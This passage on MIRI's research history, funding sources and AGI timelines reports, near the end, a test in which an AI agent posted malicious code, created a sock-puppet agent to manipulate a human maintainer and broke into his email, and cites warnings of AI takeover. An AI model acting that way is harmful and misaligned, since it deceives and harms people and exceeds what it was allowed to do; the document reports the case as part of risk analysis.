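He wrote that MIRI's view "implies that haste is essential". The staff were quite uncertain about when humanity's deadline would come, but the speed of recent progress in machine learning had alarmed many of them. He thought it very possible that MIRI could clear up enough confusion, and pass on its understanding to the people who would need it, before anybody built AGI.

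When Soares discussed the danger of helping capabilities research, however, he had longer timelines in mind. If deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, nobody would have time to use MIRI's insights to build more powerful AI, so publishing them would be fairly safe. Many at MIRI thought short timelines were at least plausible, but they disagreed, and Soares was not comfortable with a plan that would be safe only if timelines were short.

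Someone can favor this precaution without thinking that AGI is probably far off. Suppose publishing does one unit of good if AGI is close, because other researchers can use the results, and three units of harm if AGI is far off, because developers have time to exploit them. Publishing is then better only if the chance that AGI is close is above 75%. Someone who put that chance at 60% would still keep the results private.

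The policy also had benefits whether AGI was close or far off. The time saved by not writing papers is most valuable if AGI is close, and keeping insights from capabilities researchers is most valuable if it is far off. The decision to stop publishing therefore does not show which case MIRI thought more likely, only that its staff took the possibility of a long wait seriously enough to accept substantial drawbacks to guard against its dangers.

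Soares conceded that if deep learning was close to AGI, most of the potential value of MIRI's work would come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. But he also wrote that MIRI was not particularly focused on deep neural networks, and the programme's most ambitious theme was to replace gradient descent. MIRI's most ambitious work would therefore have been the least useful if AGI came soon. Open Philanthropy's advisers had made much the same criticism of agent foundations in 2016. Soares thought it possible that the easiest route to an AGI that people could align might also lead through the descendants of deep learning, in which case MIRI's insights could still apply.

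More had to go right for the new theme to be useful than for deconfusion. Deconfusion might help engineers improve whatever kind of AI they were already building, whereas a new foundation for optimisation would help only if somebody finished it, turned it into a working method and persuaded AGI developers to use it before others succeeded with gradient descent. Of the arguments that Rice and Manheim later distinguished, the case for the new theme is closest to precise specification, the one that comes nearest to needing decades.

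MIRI hoped to shorten the wait by hiring, and it roughly doubled its research team between 2017 and 2019. But Soares also suspected that stating the alignment problem precisely was a serial task, in which some confusions could not be cleared up until others had been, and this would limit how much a larger team could help. For example, if the remaining research would take a team 20 years, eight of them on steps that had to be done in sequence, doubling the team would halve only the other 12 years and cut the total to 14, and no amount of hiring would bring it below eight.

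### "Largely failed"

In its review of 2018, MIRI described progress on the new research directions as steady and significant but considerably slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software.

In December 2019, when MIRI (2019) asked donors for another $1 million, Soares reported that progress had again been slower than expected. He said he felt a little less confused every week. For example, he and his colleagues would find that three seemingly different problems all required order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison, and their ideas would become simpler. But he was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusion and strengthening his frameworks, because he had expected exciting results sooner. He still expected them reasonably soon, and added that years can pass between large results in this kind of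 research.

That is true, but it did little to help donors judge the research. A project can go years without a large result whether or not it will eventually lead to a breakthrough, and only the people inside MIRI could see the smaller results.

In December 2020 MIRI published a statement by Soares that the research he had been most excited about, an attempt to find practical foundations for alignable AI without gradient descent, had "largely failed" (MIRI 2020). He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main effort. He was unsure why it had failed, but suggested mistakes in how MIRI had carried out the project, the difficulty of the subject, and flaws in the underlying theory as possible causes.

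Whether more time would have helped depends on why the project failed. If the subject was simply hard, a longer wait for AGI might have saved the project. If MIRI carried it out badly, better management might have helped as much as extra years. If the theory was wrong, more time would have helped only by letting MIRI discover the mistake and start again. Soares still had some hope for the theory.

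The pandemic does not seem to have been the main problem. MIRI moved many of its staff out of Berkeley to rural areas in March 2020, and many researchers found they worked better there. According to MIRI, quicker feedback in these small groups contributed to its decision to change course.

Time played a part in the decision. Soares wrote that he and his colleagues had lost hope partly because they were moving too slowly, given how hard they thought alignment was and "our sense of how far off AGI may be". He argued that alignment research has a deadline, so it is better to drop a project that is slow enough for one with a real chance of affecting the first AGI systems.

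He did not say what the deadline was. If four years of work had completed a tenth of the project, the rest would take another 36 years at the same rate, so a team that expected AGI in 50 years would carry on and a team that expected it in 15 would stop. But MIRI's leaders could have decided to stop without changing their minds about when AGI would arrive. They might have expected it in 15 years even at the beginning, and started the project because they hoped to work much faster. Soares's disappointment in 2019 suggests that at least part of what changed was how fast he thought the work would go.

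MIRI's leaders abandoned their favourite project after less than four years because it was too slow, which is strong evidence that they were not relying on having decades. The decision is also some of the best evidence that the project needed more time than they expected to have, or at least that they came to believe it did.

Some of the project's staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the project, and others turned to different experiments. Soares and the other research leaders were no more hopeful about the methods popular elsewhere, and did not expect their next project to resemble them. They considered hosting several approaches, committing to an entirely new one, or using some of the 2017 insights in later plans.

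The project that Soares declared a failure was the 2017 programme, not agent foundations. MIRI (2024) described the years from 2017 to 2020 as a turn to an "engineering-heavy" set of research directions, and reported that it continued to support both agent foundations and the 2017 programme on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. Because MIRI had kept the technical details of the 2017 programme private, outside researchers could not help it work out which of the three causes was responsible for the failure.

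## Open Philanthropy's committee, Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency donors, 2017 to 2021

Outsiders could not see most of MIRI's research between 2017 and 2020, but donors paid for much more of it than before. In 2021 MIRI received its largest gift ever. The donors who gave most of this money made their decisions very differently. Open Philanthropy averaged the amounts its committee members proposed. Jaan Tallinn gave to many organisations and later let panels of recommenders direct part of his giving. Two people with cryptocurrency fortunes gave MIRI millions of dollars in tokens, and MIRI did not publish their reasons.

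### Averaging a committee

By 2019 Open Philanthropy had changed how it set grants for MIRI and several other large grantees in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the method. Open Philanthropy set up a small committee of staff and trusted outside advisers instead of relying on one programme officer. Members read material from the grantees, met to discuss it, and then each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some of it. Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals to set the grants.

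Open Philanthropy chose to average committee members' proposed grants over deciding by majority or consensus. It wanted to leave room for individual judgement, in keeping with its search for rare, very large successes. Suppose five members propose nothing, $1 million, $2 million, $3 million and $9 million for the same grantee. The average is $3 million, and the member who proposed $9 million accounts for $1.8 million of it, because each member controls a fifth of the budget. A majority would have agreed to $2 million at most, and a committee that needed everybody's consent might have given nothing.

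Averaging the members' proposals also makes it impossible to work out each member's timelines from the grant. Suppose two members both think a grantee's theory is worth $5 million if advanced AI takes more than 20 years to arrive and nothing if it comes sooner. One puts the chance of a long wait at 80% and proposes $4 million, and the other puts it at 30% and proposes $1.5 million. The average is $2.75 million, the same as if both had put the chance at 55%.

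Open Philanthropy said it set up the committee because it had struggled to decide how much to give, and had found it harder still to understand each grantee well enough for the oversight it thought proper when it supplied so much of their money. It called the committee an experiment and admitted that it was not vetting these organisations as closely as it would have liked. It also warned that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated. It disbanded the committee in February 2022.

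### The grants of 2019 and 2020

The committee set the amounts of two general support grants to MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) lists the earlier one as $2,652,500 over two years, on top of the three-year grant of 2017. That figure includes money that Open Philanthropy added in November 2019, so older sources give a lower one. MIRI later described a payment of about $1.06 million as the second half of this grant, which suggests that the original sum was about $2.1 million and the addition about $500,000. MIRI planned to spend the money on alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships.

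Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant was $7,703,750 over two years. MIRI (2020) calculated that, with the $1.06 million still to come from 2019, Open Philanthropy would provide $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. The annual sum was almost three times the $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy had decided against in 2016. The 60% share also exceeded its usual limit of half a grantee's costs.

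Open Philanthropy's annual support for MIRI rose almost ninefold between 2016 and 2020, from $500,000 to $4.38 million, and much of the increase came from MIRI's own growth. Over the same period MIRI's budget grew about 3.7 times, from $2 million to $7.3 million, and Open Philanthropy's share of it grew 2.4 times, from a quarter to three-fifths. A funder that sets its grants as a share of the grantee's budget gives more whenever other donors allow the grantee to expand. The committee could propose any sum, but MIRI had probably grown too large for the 2016 figures to be much of a guide.

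Open Philanthropy gave almost no new reasons for either grant. It wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as it had in its earlier explanations, and that the committee's combined judgement had set the amount. It used nearly the same sentence about two grants totalling $7.5 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism community and does not do alignment research like MIRI's.

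Those earlier explanations were about agent foundations and logical induction, but by 2019 MIRI's largest project was the undisclosed one. Neither grant page mentions that project or MIRI's policy of keeping results internal. MIRI may have told the committee more in the material it submitted, but outsiders could not tell whether the members had judged the new research or simply trusted the researchers.

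The pages also contain nothing about timelines or the advisers' twenty-year condition. Funding for two years did not commit anyone to a long wait, and the size of the grant is poor evidence that the members expected one.

MIRI initially announced that $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, who had agreed to support Open Philanthropy's work on the long-term future. Open Philanthropy later decided not to go ahead with the partnership, but the size of the grant did not change. Other funders supplied the money, so Delo does not belong on a list of MIRI's donors.

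MIRI wrote that its new grants had put it in an "unexpectedly good position" to grow. Its main project failed before the end of that year, but the grant was for general support, so MIRI could keep the money and look for another use for it.

### Jaan Tallinn's reasons

Tallinn became interested in MIRI after he came across an online essay by Yudkowsky in 2007, "Staring into the Singularity", which predicted that human civilisation would end in less than thirty years. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he then spent most of a year reading more than 1,000 of Yudkowsky's other articles and posts, and wrote to him to offer help. They talked for four hours in a café near San Francisco, and afterwards Tallinn wrote the institute a cheque for $5,000. By late 2018 he had given it more than $600,000.

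Jaan Tallinn also funded groups other than MIRI. Popular Science reported that he divided his money among 11 organisations with different approaches to AI safety, hoping that one would work. In 2018 he explained that he gave a little money to capable people who wanted to reduce threats to human survival, and gave more if they stayed in the field and became productive. This is a sensible rule for a donor who cannot judge the research in advance, but it works less well for undisclosed research, because the donor still needs some way to tell whether a group has become productive.

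Tallinn's views about the danger had become less settled. He had started with Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a system improves itself so quickly that its makers lose control, and he still considered it possible. He looked for flaws in arguments as he would look for bugs in a program, and he gave some weight to any argument in which he found none. By 2018 he also thought that deep learning might produce systems of roughly human ability that did not understand themselves well enough to improve suddenly. MIRI's theory was least likely to apply to such systems. He kept funding MIRI, which makes sense if he saw it as protection against one possibility among several.

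Tallinn also paid for work on existing methods. Kahn (2020) reported in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that Tallinn gave a London company, Faculty AI, ether worth about $434,000 in January 2018 and bitcoin worth about $316,000 in March 2020. The gifts paid for research on making machine learning fair, private, robust and explainable, which would be useful if AI arrived early. Tallinn told Kahn that transparency was already useful in medicine and might also make it much safer to deploy something smarter than people. The two gifts total about $750,000, more than the minimum Popular Science reported for his donations to MIRI by 2018.

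Tallinn mostly said that nobody knew how much time was left. In 2018 he thought the field was making great progress against an unknown deadline. He also gave a half-joking argument for donating faster. He thought it quite likely that the human economy would not survive the arrival of human-level AI, in which case money would become meaningless and there was no point in having a lot of it left. The argument doesn't depend on a particular date, but it reflects a worry about having too little time. Of all MIRI's large donors, Tallinn left the clearest record on this question, and nothing in it suggests that he was counting on decades.

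### How the S-process divides money

Tallinn's money also reached MIRI indirectly. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, he funded the grants programme of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity concerned with threats to human survival that began in 2017. BERI later decided to stop distributing his donations, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund took over part of that work. The fund started in 2019 with about $2 million of Tallinn's money, which came through BERI. Andrew Critch, who had worked on logical induction at MIRI, co-founded BERI, set up the fund with Tallinn's support and helped to invent its grant-making method, the S-process.

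In the S-process, a panel of recommenders reads the applications. Each recommender estimates how much good the first dollar to an organisation would do, how many dollars it could use before another would do no good, and how quickly the value falls in between. They can also put a value on saving the money for a later round. A computer then gives each recommender a share of the budget and lets them take turns spending it, $1,000 at a time, on whatever they value most at that point.

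An invented example with bigger steps shows the effect. Ada and Ben each direct $300,000, and the two applicants are a theory group and a policy group. The table gives the value Ada and Ben each put on every successive $100,000.

| Use of the next $100,000 | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Theory group | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 0 |
| Policy group | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 8, 6, 4, 2 |
| Saving for a later round | 3 every time | 5 every time |

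Ada gives her first $100,000 to theory, and Ben gives his to policy. On the next turn they do the same, because Ada values more theory at 8 and Ben values more policy at 6. On the last turn Ada values more theory at 6 and funds it again. Ben values more policy at only 4 and waiting at 5, so he saves his last $100,000. The theory group gets $300,000 even though Ben thinks its work is worthless, and the policy group gets $200,000.

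The funders decide how much each recommender directs. If Tallinn trusted Ada more and moved $100,000 from Ben to her, she would put that into theory as well, at 4. The theory group would get $400,000, the policy group $200,000, and nobody would save anything. Tallinn also chose the recommenders, though other funders and chance played some part. He could therefore let others judge each organisation while keeping a good deal of control over the result.

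Like the S-process, Open Philanthropy's committee lets each member direct an equal share of the money, because it averages their proposals. The main difference is that S-process recommenders react to each other. If Ben had liked the theory group too, Ada's gifts to it would have lowered the value he put on adding more, and he would have funded something else. Committee members who submit finished proposals can do this only by guessing what their colleagues will propose.

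Under either method, a single enthusiast can get money for research that most of the panel doubts. That suited MIRI, because someone who knew its staff well could support undisclosed work that strangers could not assess. But a recommender in a later round, which distributed $9.6 million, found that applicants did better if they could explain clearly how their work would help, if the panel already knew them, and if it believed they could carry out their plans. The first factor put MIRI at a disadvantage, but the other two clearly favored it.

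The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists two rounds through 2021 that paid MIRI itself.

| Round | Jaan Tallinn | Jed McCaleb | The fund's own money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2020 | $280,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $340,000 |
| Second half of 2020 | $543,000 | none | none | $543,000 |
| Both | $823,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $883,000 |

McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, was a funder in several of the rounds. In other rounds, MIRI also received money on behalf of AI Impacts, the forecasting project, including more than $400,000 between 2019 and 2021. That money does not count as support for MIRI's research. The fund's list gives the amount and purpose of each grant, but not the recommenders' reasons or whether MIRI applied in the rounds where it received nothing.

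### Counting Tallinn's money once

Some of Tallinn's money passed through BERI and the fund, so it is easy to count some of it twice or miss part of it. In November 2021, MIRI's *Top Contributors* listed $1,085,447 in lifetime donations from Tallinn and $1,101,000 from BERI. If all of BERI's grants to MIRI came from his donations, his total across the two entries was about $2.2 million.

It is less clear whether his line on the list already included the fund's grants. If it left them all out, his total would be about $3 million, including $20,000 of the fund's own money, which was probably his originally. There is some evidence that it left out the larger grant, since the April 2026 version of the list credits him with $546,000 more than in 2021, almost exactly the amount recommended in the second round of 2020. This could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, he had given at least $2.7 million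 by the end of 2021.

BERI also gave MIRI less than expected, $300,000 instead of the $600,000 MIRI had counted on when it estimated its reserves in early 2020. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million that year, so MIRI could afford the difference.

### Gifts in cryptocurrency

*Timeline of AI safety* attributes several donations to MIRI in 2017 to people who had become rich from that year's very high cryptocurrency prices. An anonymous investor gave $1.01 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Vitalik Buterin, who invented and co-founded Ethereum, was a major donor to MIRI's fundraiser that year.

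The anonymous investor and Vitalik Buterin both gave much more in 2021. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* reports that the investor donated 3,001 MKR tokens. Holders of these tokens vote on how to run MakerDAO, a project that issues a digital currency designed to keep a steady value. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829, and the investor became its largest donor ever. The day before MIRI announced this, Buterin unexpectedly sent it 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159. The two gifts totaled almost $20 million, about 2.7 times what MIRI had spent in 2020.

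The donors gave this money after MIRI had announced that its favourite project had largely failed. They presumably weren't paying for that project, and MIRI had not yet settled on a replacement. MIRI described the investor as a long-time supporter but published nothing that shows why either donor gave. They may have trusted Yudkowsky and Soares to find something worth doing, valued MIRI's warnings about AI, or cared about the agent foundations work that continued on a smaller scale.

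Cryptocurrency prices probably explain much of the timing of the gifts. Tallinn's ether for Faculty AI was worth about $1,240 a coin in January 2018, and Buterin's was worth about $4,170 a coin in 2021. At the earlier price, Buterin's 1,050 coins would have been worth $1.3 million. Tax may matter as well. Tallinn told Kahn that he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency, and that selling some before donating to Faculty would have incurred capital gains tax and left less to give. A donor in that position has good reason to give the coins themselves, and can give most when prices are high, regardless of what is happening in AI research.

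Tallinn therefore belongs partly among the cryptocurrency donors, though he explained his reasons much more fully. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (Tallinn, 2020), he committed to giving set amounts from 2020 to 2024. The sum depended on the price of ether, as he explained in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025). For 2024 he owed $42 million, which was 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year ($2,100), and his donations funded $51 million in grants. A fall in the price of ether would have reduced the amount he had promised to spend on the dangers of AI, even if those dangers had grown.

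### Money that MIRI could not spend until 2025

The anonymous investor limited MIRI to spending $2.5 million of the gift in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024. The remaining $5,592,829, or 36% of the total, would become available in 2025.

The condition seems to suggest that the donor did not expect AGI before 2025, since someone almost certain that it would arrive by 2024 would be unlikely to lock up a third of a gift until the following year. It rules out little else. If AGI had a 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance of the four years to 2025 passing without it would be 0.95⁴, or about 81%. At 10% a year it would be 66%, and most of the locked money would still probably be used. A donor who expected AGI in 2030 or in 2080 could have set the same condition. The last instalment fell due 11 years before the end of the advisers' twenty-year period.

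There are also ordinary reasons to release a gift slowly. MIRI had grown quickly and then given up its main project, so a donor might well have wanted to keep it from spending the whole gift before it had a new plan. An allowance of $2.5 million a year was about a third of what MIRI spent in 2020. It would keep a smaller institute going for years, but a larger one would still have to raise money from other donors.

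The condition made the gift worth less to MIRI. Soares's preference for early money in 2015 had implied a discount rate of almost 15% a year. At that rate, the restricted gift was worth about $11.4 million in 2021, 27% less than the same sum without conditions. But by 2021 MIRI had more money and fewer ideas that its leaders believed in, so the delay probably reduced the gift's value by less than 27%.

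The condition concerned MIRI's reserves, which are a poor guide to how much time a donor expects before advanced AI, because a careful donor might give any charity four years of support. Tallinn is the only large donor known to have argued from the possible end of money, and he concluded that he should give sooner.

### Who gave what, and why

Open Philanthropy's total includes a fifth grant, of $150,000, for a programme to retrain people for work in AI safety. The figures for the anonymous investor and Buterin include their 2017 and 2021 gifts and any others MIRI has reported.

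| Donor | Total by November 2021 | How they chose the sum | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous investor | $16.6 million, of which MIRI could not spend $5.6 million until 2025 | Private decision | None published |
| Open Philanthropy | $14.8 million in five grants | Staff judgement in 2016 and 2017, then a committee's average for the two grants of 2019 and 2020 | A chance that doubtful research would prove extremely valuable, more researchers and more dissent in the field, credit for early work |
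| Vitalik Buterin | $5.4 million | Private decision | None published by MIRI |
| Jaan Tallinn, including BERI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $2.2 million to $3 million | Private decisions, BERI's grants and the S-process | The importance of preparing for AI that surpasses people, support for many approaches, an unknown deadline |

Together these donors gave between $39 million and $40 million. More than half of that, $22 million, came from the two cryptocurrency donors, though MIRI received most of their money only in 2021. MIRI's *Top Contributors* names only donors who wish to be recognised, so it omits the anonymous investor and puts Open Philanthropy at the top. McCaleb is further down with $773,137, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from people in effective altruism, had given $678,994.

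Small donors had little information to help them decide whether to give. An outside reviewer compared AI safety charities every year by setting each one's published output against its budget. At the end of 2017, before MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy, the reviewer was already having difficulty assessing it. MIRI had a poorer year than in 2016 if only finished papers counted, but it might have been speeding up if the work its researchers had posted on their own forum was included. The reviewer gave no credit for the forum posts until someone wrote them up. The reviewer warned that if MIRI continued like this, it might produce a lot of valuable work that outsiders could not follow, which would be bad for donors and for people who wanted to enter the field.

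Under the nondisclosure policy, even the forum posts covered only part of the research. The yearly comparison relied on output, so it could no longer measure most of what MIRI's budget paid for.

The reviewer also thought a new charity should get its money from people who know it closely. In the reviewer's view, as the charity builds up results that strangers can check, it can turn to a larger number of less expert donors, much as a startup eventually sells shares to the public. MIRI instead stopped publishing most of its results when it was nearly 20 years old, and came to depend more on people who already trusted it. Even Open Philanthropy described its committee as a small set of "close-in people". One donor, who gave $10,000 in the winter of 2017 and thought MIRI the best choice by a wide margin, said the decision rested partly on private information.

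Donors without private information could follow the large funders. The reviewer noted that anyone who trusted Open Philanthropy's process might treat its 2017 grant as a sign of MIRI's quality. Less than two years later, Open Philanthropy cautioned donors that it had not looked into these organisations as deeply as many seemed to think.

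## MIRI's turn from research to policy, and the twenty-year condition ten years on

By the end of 2021 MIRI had more money than ever but no main project. Its leaders spent the next two years looking for a plan to replace the research they had declared a failure in 2020. They argued with researchers elsewhere about alignment, but found no approach that gave them much hope. In 2023 they decided to put policy and public communication ahead of research, and in January 2024 Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, explained why.

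### How much time MIRI thought was left

Bourgon wrote that humanity would by default develop smarter-than-human AI soon. He explained in a footnote that AGI might well be only a few years away and "no longer" seemed likely to be 30 or more years away. The words "no longer" imply that people at MIRI had once thought AGI was probably that far off, although its leaders had never published such a forecast. The footnote is weak evidence because Bourgon did not say who had thought so or when, but it is one of the few statements from MIRI itself that support the claim that it once expected to have decades.

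MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023. Their median estimate was nine years until AGI, or 2032, and the mean was 14.6 years. Most expected fewer than ten years, but one person expected 52. If ten people answered, leaving out the 52-year estimate would cut the mean to about 10.4. Six years earlier, the staff had collectively given a medium-to-high probability to AGI not arriving by 2035.

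Later statements give similar timelines. In *The Problem* (2024), a long account of its position, MIRI wrote that its staff would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported that Soares thought humanity more likely than not had less than ten years left. He had stopped paying into his retirement account about ten years earlier, around the time of Open Philanthropy's review. Americans usually pay a penalty for withdrawing from such an account before they are about 60, so for somebody in his twenties or thirties the decision shows doubt about the 2040s and 2050s, but he could have made it while still expecting another 20 years.

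### Why policy came first

According to Bourgon, MIRI thought that companies would probably build smarter-than-human AI soon and that rushing to do so would very likely kill everyone. Preventing this through research would require a far better technical understanding of alignment than anybody had. Bourgon wrote that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what the problem required. In MIRI's view, most other researchers were working on side issues or assuming the hard part away. It concluded that research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

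The alternative was an international agreement to stop. Until recently, MIRI had put much more hope in research, because it would obviously be difficult to get governments to agree on a halt and enforce it. It changed its mind partly because of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023. The models impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, and made it seem more plausible that somebody could build a catastrophic AGI with few or no new ideas.

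The public reaction also surprised MIRI. Yudkowsky's *Time* article calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs was the magazine's most visited web page for a week. When Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI, Senator Chuck Schumer opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

MIRI was not optimistic about policy either. Bourgon wrote that it seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan MIRI knew of. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it hoped for an agreement that would hold back frontier AI "for a very long time", until the world found some realistic way forward. If governments would not agree to that yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project later. MIRI's communications work supported its policy work, since it expected that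 public opinion would have to shift further before governments acted.

MIRI was now trying to gain the time its research had lacked. If AGI had about a 7.4% chance of arriving each year, the median time to its arrival would be nine years, and a theory that needed another 20 years would have about a 21% chance of being ready first. If the theory also had only a one in five chance of working at all, its overall chance would be about 4%. A treaty that held off AGI for those 20 years would raise that to 20%. On these invented figures, somebody who cared only about the theory might still choose to work on the treaty.

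That would be a reason to keep the theorists employed in the meantime, but MIRI let them go a few months later. Another of Bourgon's footnotes partly explains why. Soares and Yudkowsky believed humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human cognition first, for example by running copies of human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. If they were right, an extra 20 years would not have been enough for agent foundations as MIRI had practised it.

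In the announcement, one MIRI staff member dissented from the new order of priorities, arguing that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. This person doubted that substantial regulation would come within one to three years, and wanted MIRI to do technical work on safety standards and draw on its agent foundations experience.

### What became of the agent foundations researchers

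MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they had become increasingly pessimistic about this type of work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". Senior staff had considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it raise its own restricted funds as a separate group under MIRI's legal umbrella, as AI Impacts did, but decided that parting ways made the most sense.

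This is MIRI's clearest statement that agent foundations depended on having more time than it now expected. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that understanding these problems would help whether smarter-than-human systems came in ten years or a hundred. Ten years later, MIRI had stopped funding the work because it thought too little time remained.

Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured funding. Deciding to leave and then looking for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* felt fairly good about the theorists' split from MIRI, because they might find it easier to raise money from people who disliked MIRI's politics.

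### Money for MIRI since 2022

*MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) says that MIRI could go without a fundraiser after 2019 because it received large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and scaled back its alignment research. Donors gave much of that money while MIRI was still mainly a research institute, and it helped pay for the turn to policy. The last $5.6 million of the anonymous investor's gift became available in January 2025, six months after the agent foundations team left.

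MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, having spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million in each of the previous six years. It now had a communications team and a governance team, and still supported "a small amount" of technical alignment research. Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and the governance team published a draft treaty to halt the race to superintelligence. MIRI's median budget for 2026 was about $8 million, including $2.3 million for research, mostly on governance.

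In December 2025 MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years. It sought $6 million to raise its reserves from $10 million to two years' spending, and did not know how many past donors would fund policy and communications. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it received about $1.8 million from roughly 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which together made up 57% of the target. Returning donors supplied 62% of the individual gifts. MIRI thought the fall in cryptocurrency prices late that year might have reduced donations.

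A reader commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a list of MIRI's recent outputs and their costs. A MIRI employee replied that the institute wanted to try many unusual things without justifying each one, and was mainly seeking donations from people comfortable with that.

Two such donors more than covered the shortfall. An anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January 2026 to complete the target, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI wrote that its reserves had roughly tripled. With $10 million at the end of 2025 and $16.3 million in new money, it could fund a little over three years of planned spending.

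Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $14.8 million in five grants. Moskovitz gave two-thirds as much in a single gift, when MIRI was doing little of the research Open Philanthropy had doubted. MIRI did not publish his reasons. The gift makes more sense for a donor who expects advanced AI soon than for one who expects it to take decades, but a donor with the longer timeline could also want a treaty in place well ahead of time.

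### Who pays for agent foundations now

In 2026, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) received $37,000 from Tallinn and $166,000 from Moskovitz through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz's gift to MIRI was 60 times his grant to AFFINE, but AFFINE is only one of several groups working on agent foundations. The Fund lists the grants to these groups, although which of them count as agent foundations is partly a matter of judgement.

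| Recipient | 2025, from Tallinn | 2026, from Tallinn and Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|
| AFFINE | $244,000 in two grants | $37,000 and $166,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | $65,000 and $435,000 |
| Dovetail | none | $19,000 and $1,000,000 |
| James Payor's work on the foundations of formal verification | $202,000 | $9,000 and $198,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, Vanessa Kosoy's group | $140,000 | none |
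| John Wentworth's research | $258,000 | none |
| Total | $1,437,000 | $1,929,000 |

The 2026 total exceeds MIRI's entire 2015 spending of $1.65 million. Moskovitz, whose foundation had limited MIRI's growth because of doubts about this kind of theory, supplied 93% of it and became the theory's largest supporter on this list. More than half of the total went to Dovetail in a single large grant, which may not be repeated. MIRI receives the 2026 money for the Eisenstat Research Program on the programme's behalf, much like the arrangement it had considered and rejected for its own team.

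RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a new nonprofit with similar aims to MIRI's, whose founders include cryptographers. They want precise definitions of safety, proofs of what is impossible, and mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before using a system. They argue that testing can find failures but cannot show that an important class of failure is absent. Soares and Fallenstein made much the same case for theory in 2014, but RESI also promises working demonstrations in real systems.

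### The twenty-year condition at its halfway point

The twenty-year condition concerned transformative AI that came through deep learning by 2036. Half of that period had passed by September 2026.

Deep learning has been the route so far. The leading systems are large neural networks, and companies train them partly with a method Christiano helped invent, in which people rate a model's answers. Richard Ngo, who argues for agent foundations, wrote under *What just happened?* in 2026 that people are now much closer to building AGI but have learned nothing fundamentally new about intelligence. That is very close to the case the advisers had in mind.

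Progress has also been fast. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, from March 2026, describes exponential gains in capability and early signs of a further speed-up as AI helps to develop AI. The best-known measure covers software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, which are probably what AI does best, but a system needs no broader skills to speed up AI research. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) took the possibility of an imminent intelligence explosion very seriously, citing signs that OpenAI and Anthropic were close to AI that improves itself.

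Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported an example of what such systems can do. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete its task. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent created a second agent to pose as a user of the software and argue that the request was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

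Christiano, who had tended to be the most optimistic of the 2016 advisers about MIRI's work, described this case in Toronto in November 2026, telling the audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that by a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and that anybody trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and to be made safe.

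He gave figures a few days later in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026). He thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies did not slow down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%.

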